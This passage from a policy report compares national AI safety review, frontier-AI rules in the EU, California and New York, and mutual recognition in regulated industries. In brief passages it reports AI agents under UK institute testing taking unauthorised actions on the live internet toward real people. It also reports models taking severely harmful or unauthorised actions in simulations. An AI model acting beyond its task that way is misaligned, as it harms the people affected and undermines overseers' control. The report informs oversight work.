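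It is not known whether other Network members, such as the EU's AI Office, Japan and Canada, had early access to the restricted models, or asked for it and were refused. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and is not in the Network, so its access is little evidence of what the office could see.

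Restricting British reviewers' access can also leave other countries without findings they rely on. In May the UK institute agreed to share research with its Australian counterpart, but it cannot share results for a model it has not received.

### Two consents and one calendar

Review by consent requires the agreement of both the developer and its home government. Until 2026 the home government's agreement was easy to overlook, because the United States supported joint testing. The June directive showed that the US government could forbid access by law. The September request reportedly had no stated legal force, but a company that had just spent weeks getting an export order lifted had good reason to comply.

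A government that insists on reviewing a model first can restrict foreign reviewers' access without banning it, because the length of its review determines how much time they have left. Suppose an American developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 31 March. If American reviewers take 20 days, the UK institute has ten, which is too short for a thorough assessment by its own 2024 estimates. If the American review takes 28 days, the UK institute has two and might not finish even its automated tests.

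The developer could postpone the release, but each extra week would cost it sales and help its competitors. It is more likely to release on time and let the second institute test the model afterwards. The home government would then have prevented foreign reviewers from testing the model before release, without ever refusing them access.

If the first reviewer finds a serious weakness and the developer fixes it, the second reviewer has the advantage of testing the corrected version and can look for what remains. It could do this even in a short time if the first reviewer shared its results. Under the reported request, however, the UK institute was promised neither a date for access nor the American findings. A fixed limit on the first review, or a guaranteed period for the second, would have kept the American priority without making British testing depend on how quickly American officials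 worked. The institutes could also test at the same time, as they had in 2024.

A home government can restrict foreign reviewers' access only while the developer keeps the model private. For example, the US and UK governments did not need China's permission to test Kimi K3.

### The security case for American review first

According to Reuters, the White House wanted to secure American systems before developers shared new models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a defender repair a system or an attacker break into it. If American agencies have it first, they can look for and fix weaknesses in their own networks before more people can search for them. The argument applies even to a trustworthy ally like Britain, because a hostile state might target its employees, contractors or computers.

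Institutes are especially attractive targets for thieves because they often have more access than ordinary customers. As a trusted tester, the UK institute can switch off developers' filters against cyber misuse, so someone who stole its login details might get a more dangerous product than someone who stole a customer's. Its staff may also know of attacks on safeguards that developers have not yet blocked.

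A report by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert for RUSI, a British defence think tank, found serious security problems in the access given to outside evaluators. In Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, Hurel said that the risks, including leaks of intellectual property, tampering with models and exploitation by state-backed hackers, remained "poorly mapped". These concerns apply to any outside evaluator, including American ones.

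The UK institute has had its own security failure. In July, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no real-world harm as a result, but the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It promised to give agents internet access only where it could justify it, monitor tests as they ran, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model might go beyond its task. It also planned an independent review by METR.

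By 1 October the institute had made these three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and was resuming most of its testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the changes as a first phase. The reported reversal came ten days later, but no public account links it to the changes.

The incident is a good reason to set security conditions for testers, but a weaker reason to put American reviewers first. American developers had similar failures in their own tests that summer, and the official quoted by Politico did not mention the incident. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from British testers removes one possible route for theft but leaves an easier one, which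 is stealing it from the developer. Testers can also do much of their work on a model that stays on the developer's computers, without holding the weights.

The American argument is therefore strongest for a short delay. An agency that needs two weeks to check its most important systems can reasonably ask for them. The longer the delay, the more the government has to explain why it has not finished and why an ally with its own hospitals and power stations to protect should keep waiting.

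### What a second tester adds

The British case depends on testers missing different flaws. Suppose two institutes each find 60% of a model's serious flaws. If they search independently, the second will find 60% of the 40% that the first missed, so together they will find 84%. If both use the same attacks, the second may find almost nothing new. The UK and US institutes have shared some methods, so the real gain is probably somewhere in between.

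The case of Fable 5 is some evidence that more testers find more flaws. The US government, the UK institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, yet Amazon and other companies still raised concerns after its release. But the UK institute's testing had not prevented this, and Anthropic considered the weakness minor. The case is stronger evidence for using a wide range of testers than for including any particular government's institute.

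Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. This shows that its work is useful to developers, but not how many of those vulnerabilities the Americans had missed. The joint work in 2025 is better evidence, because the institutes examined different parts of OpenAI's products and found different weaknesses. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that the British institute had more overall capacity than the American one. If he is right, the September request held back the better-equipped tester.

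Mythos 5.1 was an awkward model to leave out of pre-launch testing because the UK institute had seen its predecessor behave badly in July. Anthropic then reported that in its own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The company cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. With access before launch, the institute could have checked whether the improvement also appeared in its own tests.

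A later check would still have been worthwhile, since a developer can strengthen filters or withdraw a model after release. But changes are slower and more expensive once customers are using the model. In a second look at GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, the institute found that the model took unauthorised actions in simulated tests more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Critics in Britain drew opposite lessons from the dispute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected the US government to increasingly treat the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relied on Britain's AI institute for more than two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require developers to take part, but it could not lift an American export control,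 so a developer subject to both might have to keep its model out of Britain.

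## How differing national requirements interact

A developer can usually obey several governments at once, though it may have to do extra paperwork, release a model later or change the product in some countries. A clash between laws, such as a British testing law and an American export control, would be an extreme case. How much work compliance takes depends on what each government wants a safety protocol to contain.

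### What a protocol must contain

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way for providers of the most capable models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

Each signatory writes a protocol, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. The protocol must explain when the developer will run quick tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and who in the company is responsible. It must also forecast when a model will exceed the highest risk level that the developer's existing models have reached. For each new model, the signatory must also submit a report that includes test results, at least five random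 samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a detailed justification for going ahead.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is less demanding. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's published protocol must cover. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

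New York now has nearly the same list. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, an accompanying memorandum objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps California's ten topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each. It also lets a new office in the state's financial services department add reporting rules.

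The federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Its four parts are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the message to companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the dates reported by Stan (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

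| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | General-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier models of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
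| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the developer finds | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving weapons, an unsupervised attack or crime, or loss of control | Same as California | None named in the December deadlines |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | Developer | Developer | Each company sets its own minimum standards |
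| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Not required; developer describes its use of third parties | Same as California | Each company hires an external auditor |
| Filed or published | Full protocol and model report to the AI Office; public summaries where needed | Published protocol and model report; summaries of internal-use risks to the state | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Public roadmap for technical controls |
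| When | Protocol final two weeks before release; model report normally by release; incident reports in 2 to 15 days | Model report by release; internal-use summaries normally every three months; incident reports in 15 days | From 1 January 2027; as California, but incident reports in 72 hours | Team, auditor and roadmap by 31 December 2026; standards and, if possible, a board review by 31 January 2027 |

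All four texts leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. One company might hold back a model that doubles novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task, while another might hold back only a model that makes them five times as successful. The AI Office could question either threshold, but both companies could comply with SB 53. Making the four texts identical would therefore not make companies equally cautious.

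New York may go further with two proposed bills. *An Act to amend the general business law*, a separate bill from May 2026, would have the state set minimum standards for protocols by July 2028. Another State Senate bill deals with outside verifiers that developers would hire to check whether the developers follow their own protocols.

### When one rule is stricter

Some rules on outside testing are stricter than others. The EU Code requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. The developer must give them enough time, at least 20 business days for most tests, and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip outside testing only if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

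California requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and report how far they were involved with each model. A developer that used none would apparently only have to say so. A developer that followed the EU Code on this point would also meet California's requirements, but one that did only what California requires could fall short of the Code.

If a criminal steals a model's weights but nobody is hurt, a signatory of the EU Code must report the theft within five days. In California and New York, the theft is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, or leads to a catastrophe as the laws define it.

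The EU rules are not always the strictest. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone dies, New York requires a report within 72 hours, while the EU Code allows ten days. If a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid, the Code allows only two days. A developer that wants to follow the strictest rule has to compare the texts clause by clause.

### Different measures of the same risk

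California and New York set their computing threshold at 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion), including any later training. The EU Code's coverage depends on a model's capability instead. A developer that found a more efficient way to train could match the strongest models while staying below the states' threshold, so its model would fall under the Code but not under either state's law.

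The EU Code and the state laws define cyberattack risk differently. The EU Code covers models that make sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks easier for people to carry out. The state laws cover cyberattacks only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose tests show that a model is very good at attacking hospital networks, but only when an experienced criminal directs each step. The same result could put the model in a high risk tier in Europe but not count as a catastrophic risk from cyberattacks in California.

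The state laws also measure harm one incident at a time. If criminals used a model in 100 separate attacks and seriously injured ten people in each, 1,000 people would be hurt, but no attack would pass the threshold of 50. The EU Code has no such minimum for a single incident, and under it developers should consider harm that can spread widely.

Biological risks raise a similar problem. A model that increased novices' success rate from 10% to 30% might significantly lower the barrier to making a weapon, which is one of the Code's tests, without providing the "expert-level assistance" in the American definitions. A European reviewer who read only that a model posed "no catastrophic risk" under SB 53 would not know whether it had passed the European test.

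### Different deadlines

European rules can delay a worldwide release even if the developer has finished everything else. A signatory has to finalise its protocol at least two weeks before the model goes on the European market, and outside evaluators will often need four working weeks. The model report is normally due by the release date. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must still send an interim version promptly. In California and New York, the developer can publish its report on the day of release.

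After an accident, the developer has less control over when it reports. Suppose it learns on 1 March 2027 that its model, acting on its own, has irreversibly damaged a power grid and that more than 50 people have been seriously injured. It must report to the AI Office by 3 March, to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. If lives are still in immediate danger, both states also require it to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

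The reports also differ in content. The first European report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the developer's planned response, as far as the developer knows them. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The states require little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. For the first two weeks, three authorities could have different accounts of the same accident, and the earliest would probably contain the most mistakes.

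Under the American commitments, companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, the day before New York's RAISE Act takes effect, but Stan reported that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Developers may therefore have to publish their safety protocols in New York before any auditor has reported on how well the protocols work.

### When two governments give opposite orders

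The classified hacking tests under President Trump's June order could show that an American developer's model can attack power companies. The EU Code requires the developer to include all relevant test results in its report to the AI Office, but American law could forbid it to disclose the classified ones.

The Code lets a signatory redact its model report where national security law requires it to. The signatory can also run "proxy evaluations", which test a similar ability without using classified material. The developer would then comply with the law in both places, but if no good proxy existed, the AI Office would lack evidence about one of the model's most dangerous abilities.

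Signatories can redact model reports to comply with foreign security laws, but they must give the AI Office their protocols unredacted. They can redact incident reports only to comply with other EU laws. A careful developer would therefore keep classified details out of its protocol. It could describe a hacking threshold there in general terms and put the exact score in the model report, where it could redact it. But if classified information were essential to explaining an accident, the developer would still face conflicting requirements.

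California and New York allow developers to redact published documents for reasons that include trade secrets, cybersecurity, American national security and compliance with federal law. The developer must explain the redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. California's law, SB 53, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Neither state's law makes an exception for foreign legislation. If Chinese law barred a Chinese developer from disclosing how its model performed on hacking tests, the developer might try to rely on the exception for trade secrets or cybersecurity. If that failed, it would have to break Chinese law, break the state's law or stay out of the state.

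The June export controls on Mythos 5 could have caused a conflict of this kind. If the AI Office had demanded access, Anthropic would have had to refuse or ask the US government for a licence. But the office's enforcement powers did not begin until August, and it is not known to have demanded anything since then that the United States forbade a developer to provide.

### How developers can respond

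The simplest response is to follow the strictest rule everywhere. A developer could write one protocol that covers all the risks in the EU Code, publish it in the detail that New York requires, and report every incident by the earliest deadline. This takes little extra work where the company already does what the rules require. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the Code with leading companies' existing commitments and practices, which helps to identify the remaining gaps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code might indicate which practices will shape expectations in other countries.

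Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was an emergency version of this response. It shows that the approach can harm people a restriction does not cover, since users in the United States lost access to both models. The approach also fails when two governments give opposite orders, because a developer cannot obey both.

A developer can instead *release different versions* in different regions. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 let companies and individuals based in the European Union use the text-only versions but not those that could interpret images. Meta's dispute with European regulators was about personal data, so this is evidence that developers will split a product by region, but not that they have done so because of safety protocols.

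Releasing a weaker version of a model in Europe might save a developer less work than it hoped. In the EU Code, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few safeguards. So the developer would probably still have to assess the stronger model from which it made the European one. If it published the stronger version's weights elsewhere, people in Europe could also download them.

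A developer may find it easier to delay or withhold a release in one jurisdiction than in all of them. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a week, a fifth of it in the European Union, and outside evaluators need four more weeks. Delaying the release everywhere would cost the developer $400 million in sales, while delaying it only in the EU would cost $80 million. The developer would have a strong financial reason to release the model elsewhere first, even though the evaluators might find a flaw that also endangered customers there.

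The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers already delay or withhold some models in Britain and the European Union, but its figures cover delays for any reason. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. Avoiding New York's rules by withholding a model would be harder than avoiding a country's, because the RAISE Act also applies to models that a developer builds or runs partly in the state.

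A developer might also *choose the most lenient reviewer*. No frontier developer is known to have moved its business to get an easier review, and a developer would gain little by moving while no government approves protocols. But under the American accord each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the developer and free to reach their own conclusions. This would rule out a firm that relied on one developer for most of its income, but a developer could still choose the least demanding of several qualified firms.

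### What shared standards could change

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as measuring a risk or reporting an accident. Most standards are voluntary, but a law can refer to one and make it binding. Shared standards could remove many of the differences in measurement and timing without requiring governments to pass identical laws.

Existing rules already allow for the use of shared standards. Developers in California and New York must describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their protocols. Signatories of the EU Code may be able to rely on international standards that address the same matters. When identifying risks, signatories must also consider relevant information from bodies such as the Network of AI institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed those bodies for this purpose.

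The main international forum is SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations have equal votes. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members, 31 published standards and 35 more in progress. It could give regulators a common vocabulary, but it works slowly. Committees usually revise standards every five years, while Anthropic moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 within about three months.

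The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, and they cooperate with ISO and IEC. Until an official European standard exists, the Act lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models use the EU Code to show compliance. If the European bodies turned parts of the Code into a standard and ISO and IEC then adopted it, a Japanese or Canadian regulator could use the same requirements without referring to European law.

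AI institutes could contribute technical knowledge that general standards bodies often lack. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three routes by how quickly they could respond to new developments, how widely countries would accept the results and how much expertise they could draw on.

In the first route, institutes in the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration would write standards together. Fort rated this group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, because most of the members are rich countries allied to the United States. This group would suit standards that depend on similar values and attitudes to risk, including safety thresholds. Most of the institutes would need broader mandates and more staff. The institutes could later submit their standards to SC 42.

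The second route is an agreement between the United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul countries. It scored medium on speed and legitimacy and high on expertise. Fort suggested starting with incident response plans, which could build trust even if the two governments disagreed about much else. American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies would be the main obstacle.

The third route, working through SC 42, scored high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. Each country has only one official representative in ISO, usually its standards body, so institutes would mostly act as advisers. Fort thought this route best for shared vocabulary and for standards that help systems work together. Governments could use all three routes at once.

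The scores are Fort's judgements, but they fit what has happened since. The Network, which has nearly the same members as the first group, produced guidance on automated tests within two years. It did not agree on safety thresholds, which Fort had considered a good subject for such a group. Agreeing on test guidance was easier than agreeing on a protocol because members can describe a test in the same way without accepting the same amount of risk.

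Under its October 2026 plan, the UK institute will develop voluntary best practice first and leave formal standards until later. This is faster than waiting for SC 42, and the institute can revise its advice as models change.

British advice could affect what developers have to do in the EU. The EU Code defines best practice as what providers of the most capable models accept as best at the time, and signatories are often expected to go beyond it. If most leading developers adopted a control recommended by the UK, it could become part of the minimum expected in the EU without any agreement between the two governments. But developers that wanted to avoid a new obligation would have a reason not to adopt it.

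### Which differences are worth keeping

Different rules let governments learn from one another. California and New York now define incidents almost identically, but California gives developers 15 days to report them and New York gives 72 hours. California must publish yearly summaries of reported incidents from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Because many of the same companies will report to both states, officials can compare the two systems fairly well. California will have a reason to keep its longer deadline if New York's reports prove full of mistakes, and a reason to copy New York if the faster reports help officials stop an attack from spreading.

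Countries also have different vulnerabilities and values. The EU Code covers harmful manipulation because manipulation can undermine elections and fundamental rights, while the American state laws focus on physical harm and property damage. A country with one fragile electricity grid might reasonably accept less hacking risk than a country with many independent ones. A single international threshold would override such choices, and a mistake in it would affect everyone.

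However, every extra form takes time from fixing the problem after an accident, because the engineers who understand what happened also have to explain it to each authority. Differing requirements also give developers a reason to leave small markets until last. President Trump made a broader version of this argument in a December 2025 executive order, which directed agencies to challenge burdensome state laws to create one national standard instead of "50 discordant State ones" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A single standard would be simpler for developers, but a weak one would also remove the stricter rules that might have exposed its faults.

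Governments could remove the differences that protect nobody, such as incompatible incident forms and different names for the same test, and keep those that reflect a real choice about risk. New York has partly done this by adopting California's definitions but keeping its own shorter deadline.

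## How mutual recognition works in other regulated industries

Governments already use each other's safety work on chemicals, cancer drugs, computer security products and aircraft, even though they often disagree about how much risk to accept. How much they leave to another country varies by industry. A chemicals regulator accepts a foreign laboratory's data but draws its own conclusions, while an aviation authority may approve a foreign airliner after examining only part of the design itself.

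| Scheme | What a company submits | Who does most of the checking | What other countries must accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data (chemicals) | Safety studies | National inspectors of the laboratories | The data |
| Project Orbis (cancer drugs) | The same application to several agencies | Each agency, with shared analysis | Nothing |
| Common Criteria (IT products) | A product and a description of its security functions | A licensed laboratory and a national certification body | The certificate, up to a set level |
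| Aviation agreements | An aircraft design and evidence that it meets the rules | The authority in the manufacturer's country | Most of that authority's findings |

### Chemicals: accepting the data

Before a company can sell a pesticide, regulators want to know whether it causes cancer, harms fish or stays in the soil. A single cancer study in rats can take two years, so repeating every study in every country would waste a lot of money and animals. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires members to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's test methods and its rules of Good Laboratory Practice. The requirement is legally binding, and some countries outside the OECD have also accepted it.

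The OECD now has more than 160 test methods and has amended the collection almost every year. Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory plans, records and reports a study. One named person is responsible for the whole study, and quality assurance staff who take no part in it check that the laboratory follows the rules. The laboratory also keeps its original records, so an inspector can trace a number in the final report to the original observation. American regulators saw the need for this in the 1970s, when they found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had invented some of its results.

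A country that accepts a foreign study can still draw its own conclusion about the chemical. Suppose a British laboratory finds that a pesticide does not harm rats at a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Regulators commonly divide such a figure by 100, because people may be more sensitive than rats and some people are more sensitive than others. A country that did this would allow a daily intake of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, while another might divide by 1,000 to give children extra protection and allow only 0.01. Each country also decides which studies it requires, so a company may still have to run an extra one for a cautious regulator.

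National inspectors check the laboratories. In the United Kingdom, they return every 12 to 30 months after the first inspection, according to *Good laboratory practice (GLP) for safety tests on chemicals* (2025). They review the quality systems, inspect the premises and audit both finished and current studies. They normally give at least ten working days' notice but can arrive unannounced. Laboratories fund the inspections through annual fees of £1,825 to £36,510.

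The OECD evaluates each national inspection programme every ten years, and the result determines whether other members must accept that country's data. The Government of Canada explains in its guidance on laboratory practice that a 1989 OECD act limited the duty of acceptance to data from countries with a monitoring authority. Members that have not passed an evaluation must still accept data from those that have, but other members do not have to accept theirs. The OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes* lists Chile, Iceland and Luxembourg among the members that have not passed. Acceptance can also be limited to certain types of product. Argentina, which is not an OECD member, has full status only for industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides.

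A receiving country can question one study without leaving the system. Members must have a procedure for answering requests about a laboratory's compliance "where good reason exists", according to the OECD's *Recommendations for Requesting and Carrying Out Inspections and Study Audits* (2000). If the laboratory is found to have broken the rules, the study no longer meets the conditions for acceptance. The OECD later wrote advice for the officials who receive studies, *Guidance for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019), so they are not expected to rely on a laboratory's own claim that it complied.

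The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimated that the organisation's work on chemicals saves more than €309 million a year, much of it through the data system. The OECD also estimated that the system spares almost 33,000 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals alone. Both estimates depend on how many studies countries would otherwise have demanded. The system has lasted more than 40 years, probably in part because it saves companies money without making any government change its decisions.

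### Cancer drugs: reviewing together and deciding separately

Drug companies often apply for approval in the United States first and in smaller markets months later, so patients there have to wait. In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Orbis to let several agencies review a new cancer drug at about the same time. The first review, with Australia and Canada, was of a treatment for endometrial cancer. FDA's *Project Orbis* now lists six more partners: Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The FDA coordinates the work, according to the British medicines regulator (MHRA's *Project Orbis*).

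The company sends an application to each agency, along with a plan showing where and when it will apply. It also signs a separate letter for each partner that permits the FDA to share "any data or information" about the application. Confidentiality rules would otherwise keep the agencies from discussing most of the evidence. The reviewers work from a shared template, the Assessment Aid, in which the company sets out its case and the agency adds its assessment.

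Agencies work together most closely when they receive the application within about a month of each other. They can then compare questions, hold joint meetings and learn of problems that colleagues abroad have found. A partner that receives the application much later may get only the FDA's finished review, which still saves work but comes too late for the partner to influence the FDA's analysis. A small agency may also find it hard to disagree with a long report from a larger one.

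No Orbis partner has to accept another's decision. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours but the company cannot yet show that patients live longer. The FDA might approve it on condition that the company completes another trial, while the Swiss regulator might wait for the results. Both would have used the same evidence and perhaps much of the same analysis. Orbis therefore creates weaker legal duties than the chemicals system, although its partners share much more of their reasoning.

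No agency has promised to accept another's findings, so the project has no inspectors to check the agencies and needs no procedure for suspending recognition. Reviewers check each other informally by reading and questioning their counterparts' work. An agency that lost confidence in a partner could disregard that partner's analysis or stay out of the next review.

In an interview, an FDA official counted 633 applications for 79 products, an average of eight per product. The official also said that companies considered the project a major advance and that partners wanted to extend it to other diseases. The count shows that companies use the project heavily, but not how much sooner patients received the drugs. FDA's *International Regulatory Collaboration* mentions several difficulties of working together, including time zones, translation and national deadlines that start and end at different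 times. The European Medicines Agency, which handles the largest group of countries outside the project, planned to take part only as an observer from 2023.

### IT products: accepting a certificate up to a limit

A government that buys a firewall or an encrypted disk wants some assurance that the product's security functions work. Common Criteria is an international standard for testing such products. The countries that use it have agreed to accept one another's certificates, so a manufacturer can avoid a separate evaluation for each government customer.

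The manufacturer first writes a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and the functions that resist them. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, examines the design and tries to break in. The national certification body supervises the laboratory, reviews its findings and decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate covers one version of the product in a stated configuration. It does not guarantee that the product has no flaws or require any government to buy it.

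The standard has seven levels of assurance. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is necessarily more secure. Members once recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they cut the general limit to level 2 because they wanted evaluations that other laboratories could compare and reproduce. Members can still recognise certificates up to level 4 if the product meets detailed requirements that they have agreed for its type. International groups of experts have written such requirements for products including network devices, disk encryption and databases.

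Above the limit, each country decides for itself. A bank card chip may need protection from attackers with laboratory equipment and weeks to work, and few certification bodies have the skills to judge that protection. Some European countries therefore agreed separately to recognise higher levels among themselves. The European Union has since introduced its own scheme based on the same criteria, and CSEC, the Swedish certification body, has published procedures for running the two side by side.

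Countries can join the Common Criteria arrangement to recognise certificates without issuing any themselves. The arrangement reached 36 participants when Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), while 18 countries issued certificates as of March 2023. The British cybersecurity centre stopped issuing them in 2019 after concluding that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and that few British developers wanted it. The United Kingdom still recognises certificates from abroad. It saved the cost of running a national scheme, but it now relies on other countries to run theirs properly.

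A new certification body has to show experts from other members how it handles a real evaluation before those members recognise its certificates. Members then assess one another periodically. They can refuse a certificate if accepting it would break their own laws, or if the product is meant to protect classified information. Since June 2019, they have also limited how long recognition lasts by moving a certificate to an archive five years after its issue unless its holder gets an extension. Attackers learn new methods in five years, so an old test is weak evidence that a product is secure, even if the product has not changed.

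### Aviation: relying on the manufacturer's home authority

An aircraft needs a type certificate, an official finding that its design meets safety rules. The aviation authority in the manufacturer's home country issues the first one. Other countries then validate it by issuing their own certificates, based mainly on the first authority's work. Bilateral agreements set out how much each side will check for itself.

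The aviation safety agreement between the United States and the European Union took effect in 2011. An American manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in Europe shows the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets American rules, using calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA passes the application to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's engineers learn how the aircraft works and choose what to examine, mostly new technology, points where the European rules differ and subjects that have caused trouble before. EASA accepts the FAA's findings on the rest. For many small design changes, neither side reviews the other's approval.

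Foreign aviation authorities have good reason to accept the FAA's certification of a design instead of repeating it. The FAA has worked with American manufacturers for decades, and a full second certification would take thousands of hours from the few engineers who can do it. American and European rules are also similar enough that a design that meets one set will usually meet most of the other. Validation therefore focuses on the differences between the rules, whereas the chemicals system relies on everyone using the same test.

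The two authorities supervise the agreement through a joint board, and each can visit the other and sample its work. Either can act at once if it sees an immediate danger. If they cannot settle a disagreement about the quality of each other's work, either can suspend its acceptance of the other's findings. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, also audits how countries oversee aviation.

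### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and EASA validated it less than three weeks later, after reviewing the design in parallel. The aircraft was a new version of a 1960s model, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two.

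On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading had repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not recover.

EASA and other foreign authorities accepted, largely on the FAA's findings, that the 737 MAX's flight controls met the safety rules. They also accepted that pilots of older 737s could switch to it without simulator training. The FAA had left much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. European passengers' safety therefore depended on EASA's trust in the FAA and the FAA's trust in Boeing's own staff.

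The weakness was in the American certification. In April 2019 the FAA set up a review panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with nine foreign authorities and NASA. The panel reported that October that Boeing's certification documents contained no assessment of MCAS as a complete system. It also found that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. A US House committee later found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, with a result the pilot called catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software, and as a result the manuals omitted it.

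EASA might have found the fault in 2017 with a more thorough review, but only if its engineers had asked for the simulator results or run their own test. The documents that Boeing gave the FAA were incomplete, so reading them would not have been enough.

In March 2019, foreign authorities stopped relying on the FAA within days of the second Boeing 737 MAX crash. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March, while the FAA told other countries that it was still safe to fly. Australia, Singapore, the United Kingdom and EASA suspended flights the next day. Canada followed on 13 March, after its experts saw similarities between satellite tracking data from the two flights that crashed. The United States grounded the aircraft later that day.

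These authorities could act without proving that Boeing's design was faulty. If they had needed the FAA's agreement or the final accident report, the aircraft would have kept flying over their territory for longer. But they had waited more than four months after the first crash. In November 2018 the FAA had told pilots how to respond to the fault, and foreign authorities had treated this as sufficient. An internal FAA analysis from that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The House committee made the estimate public a year later.

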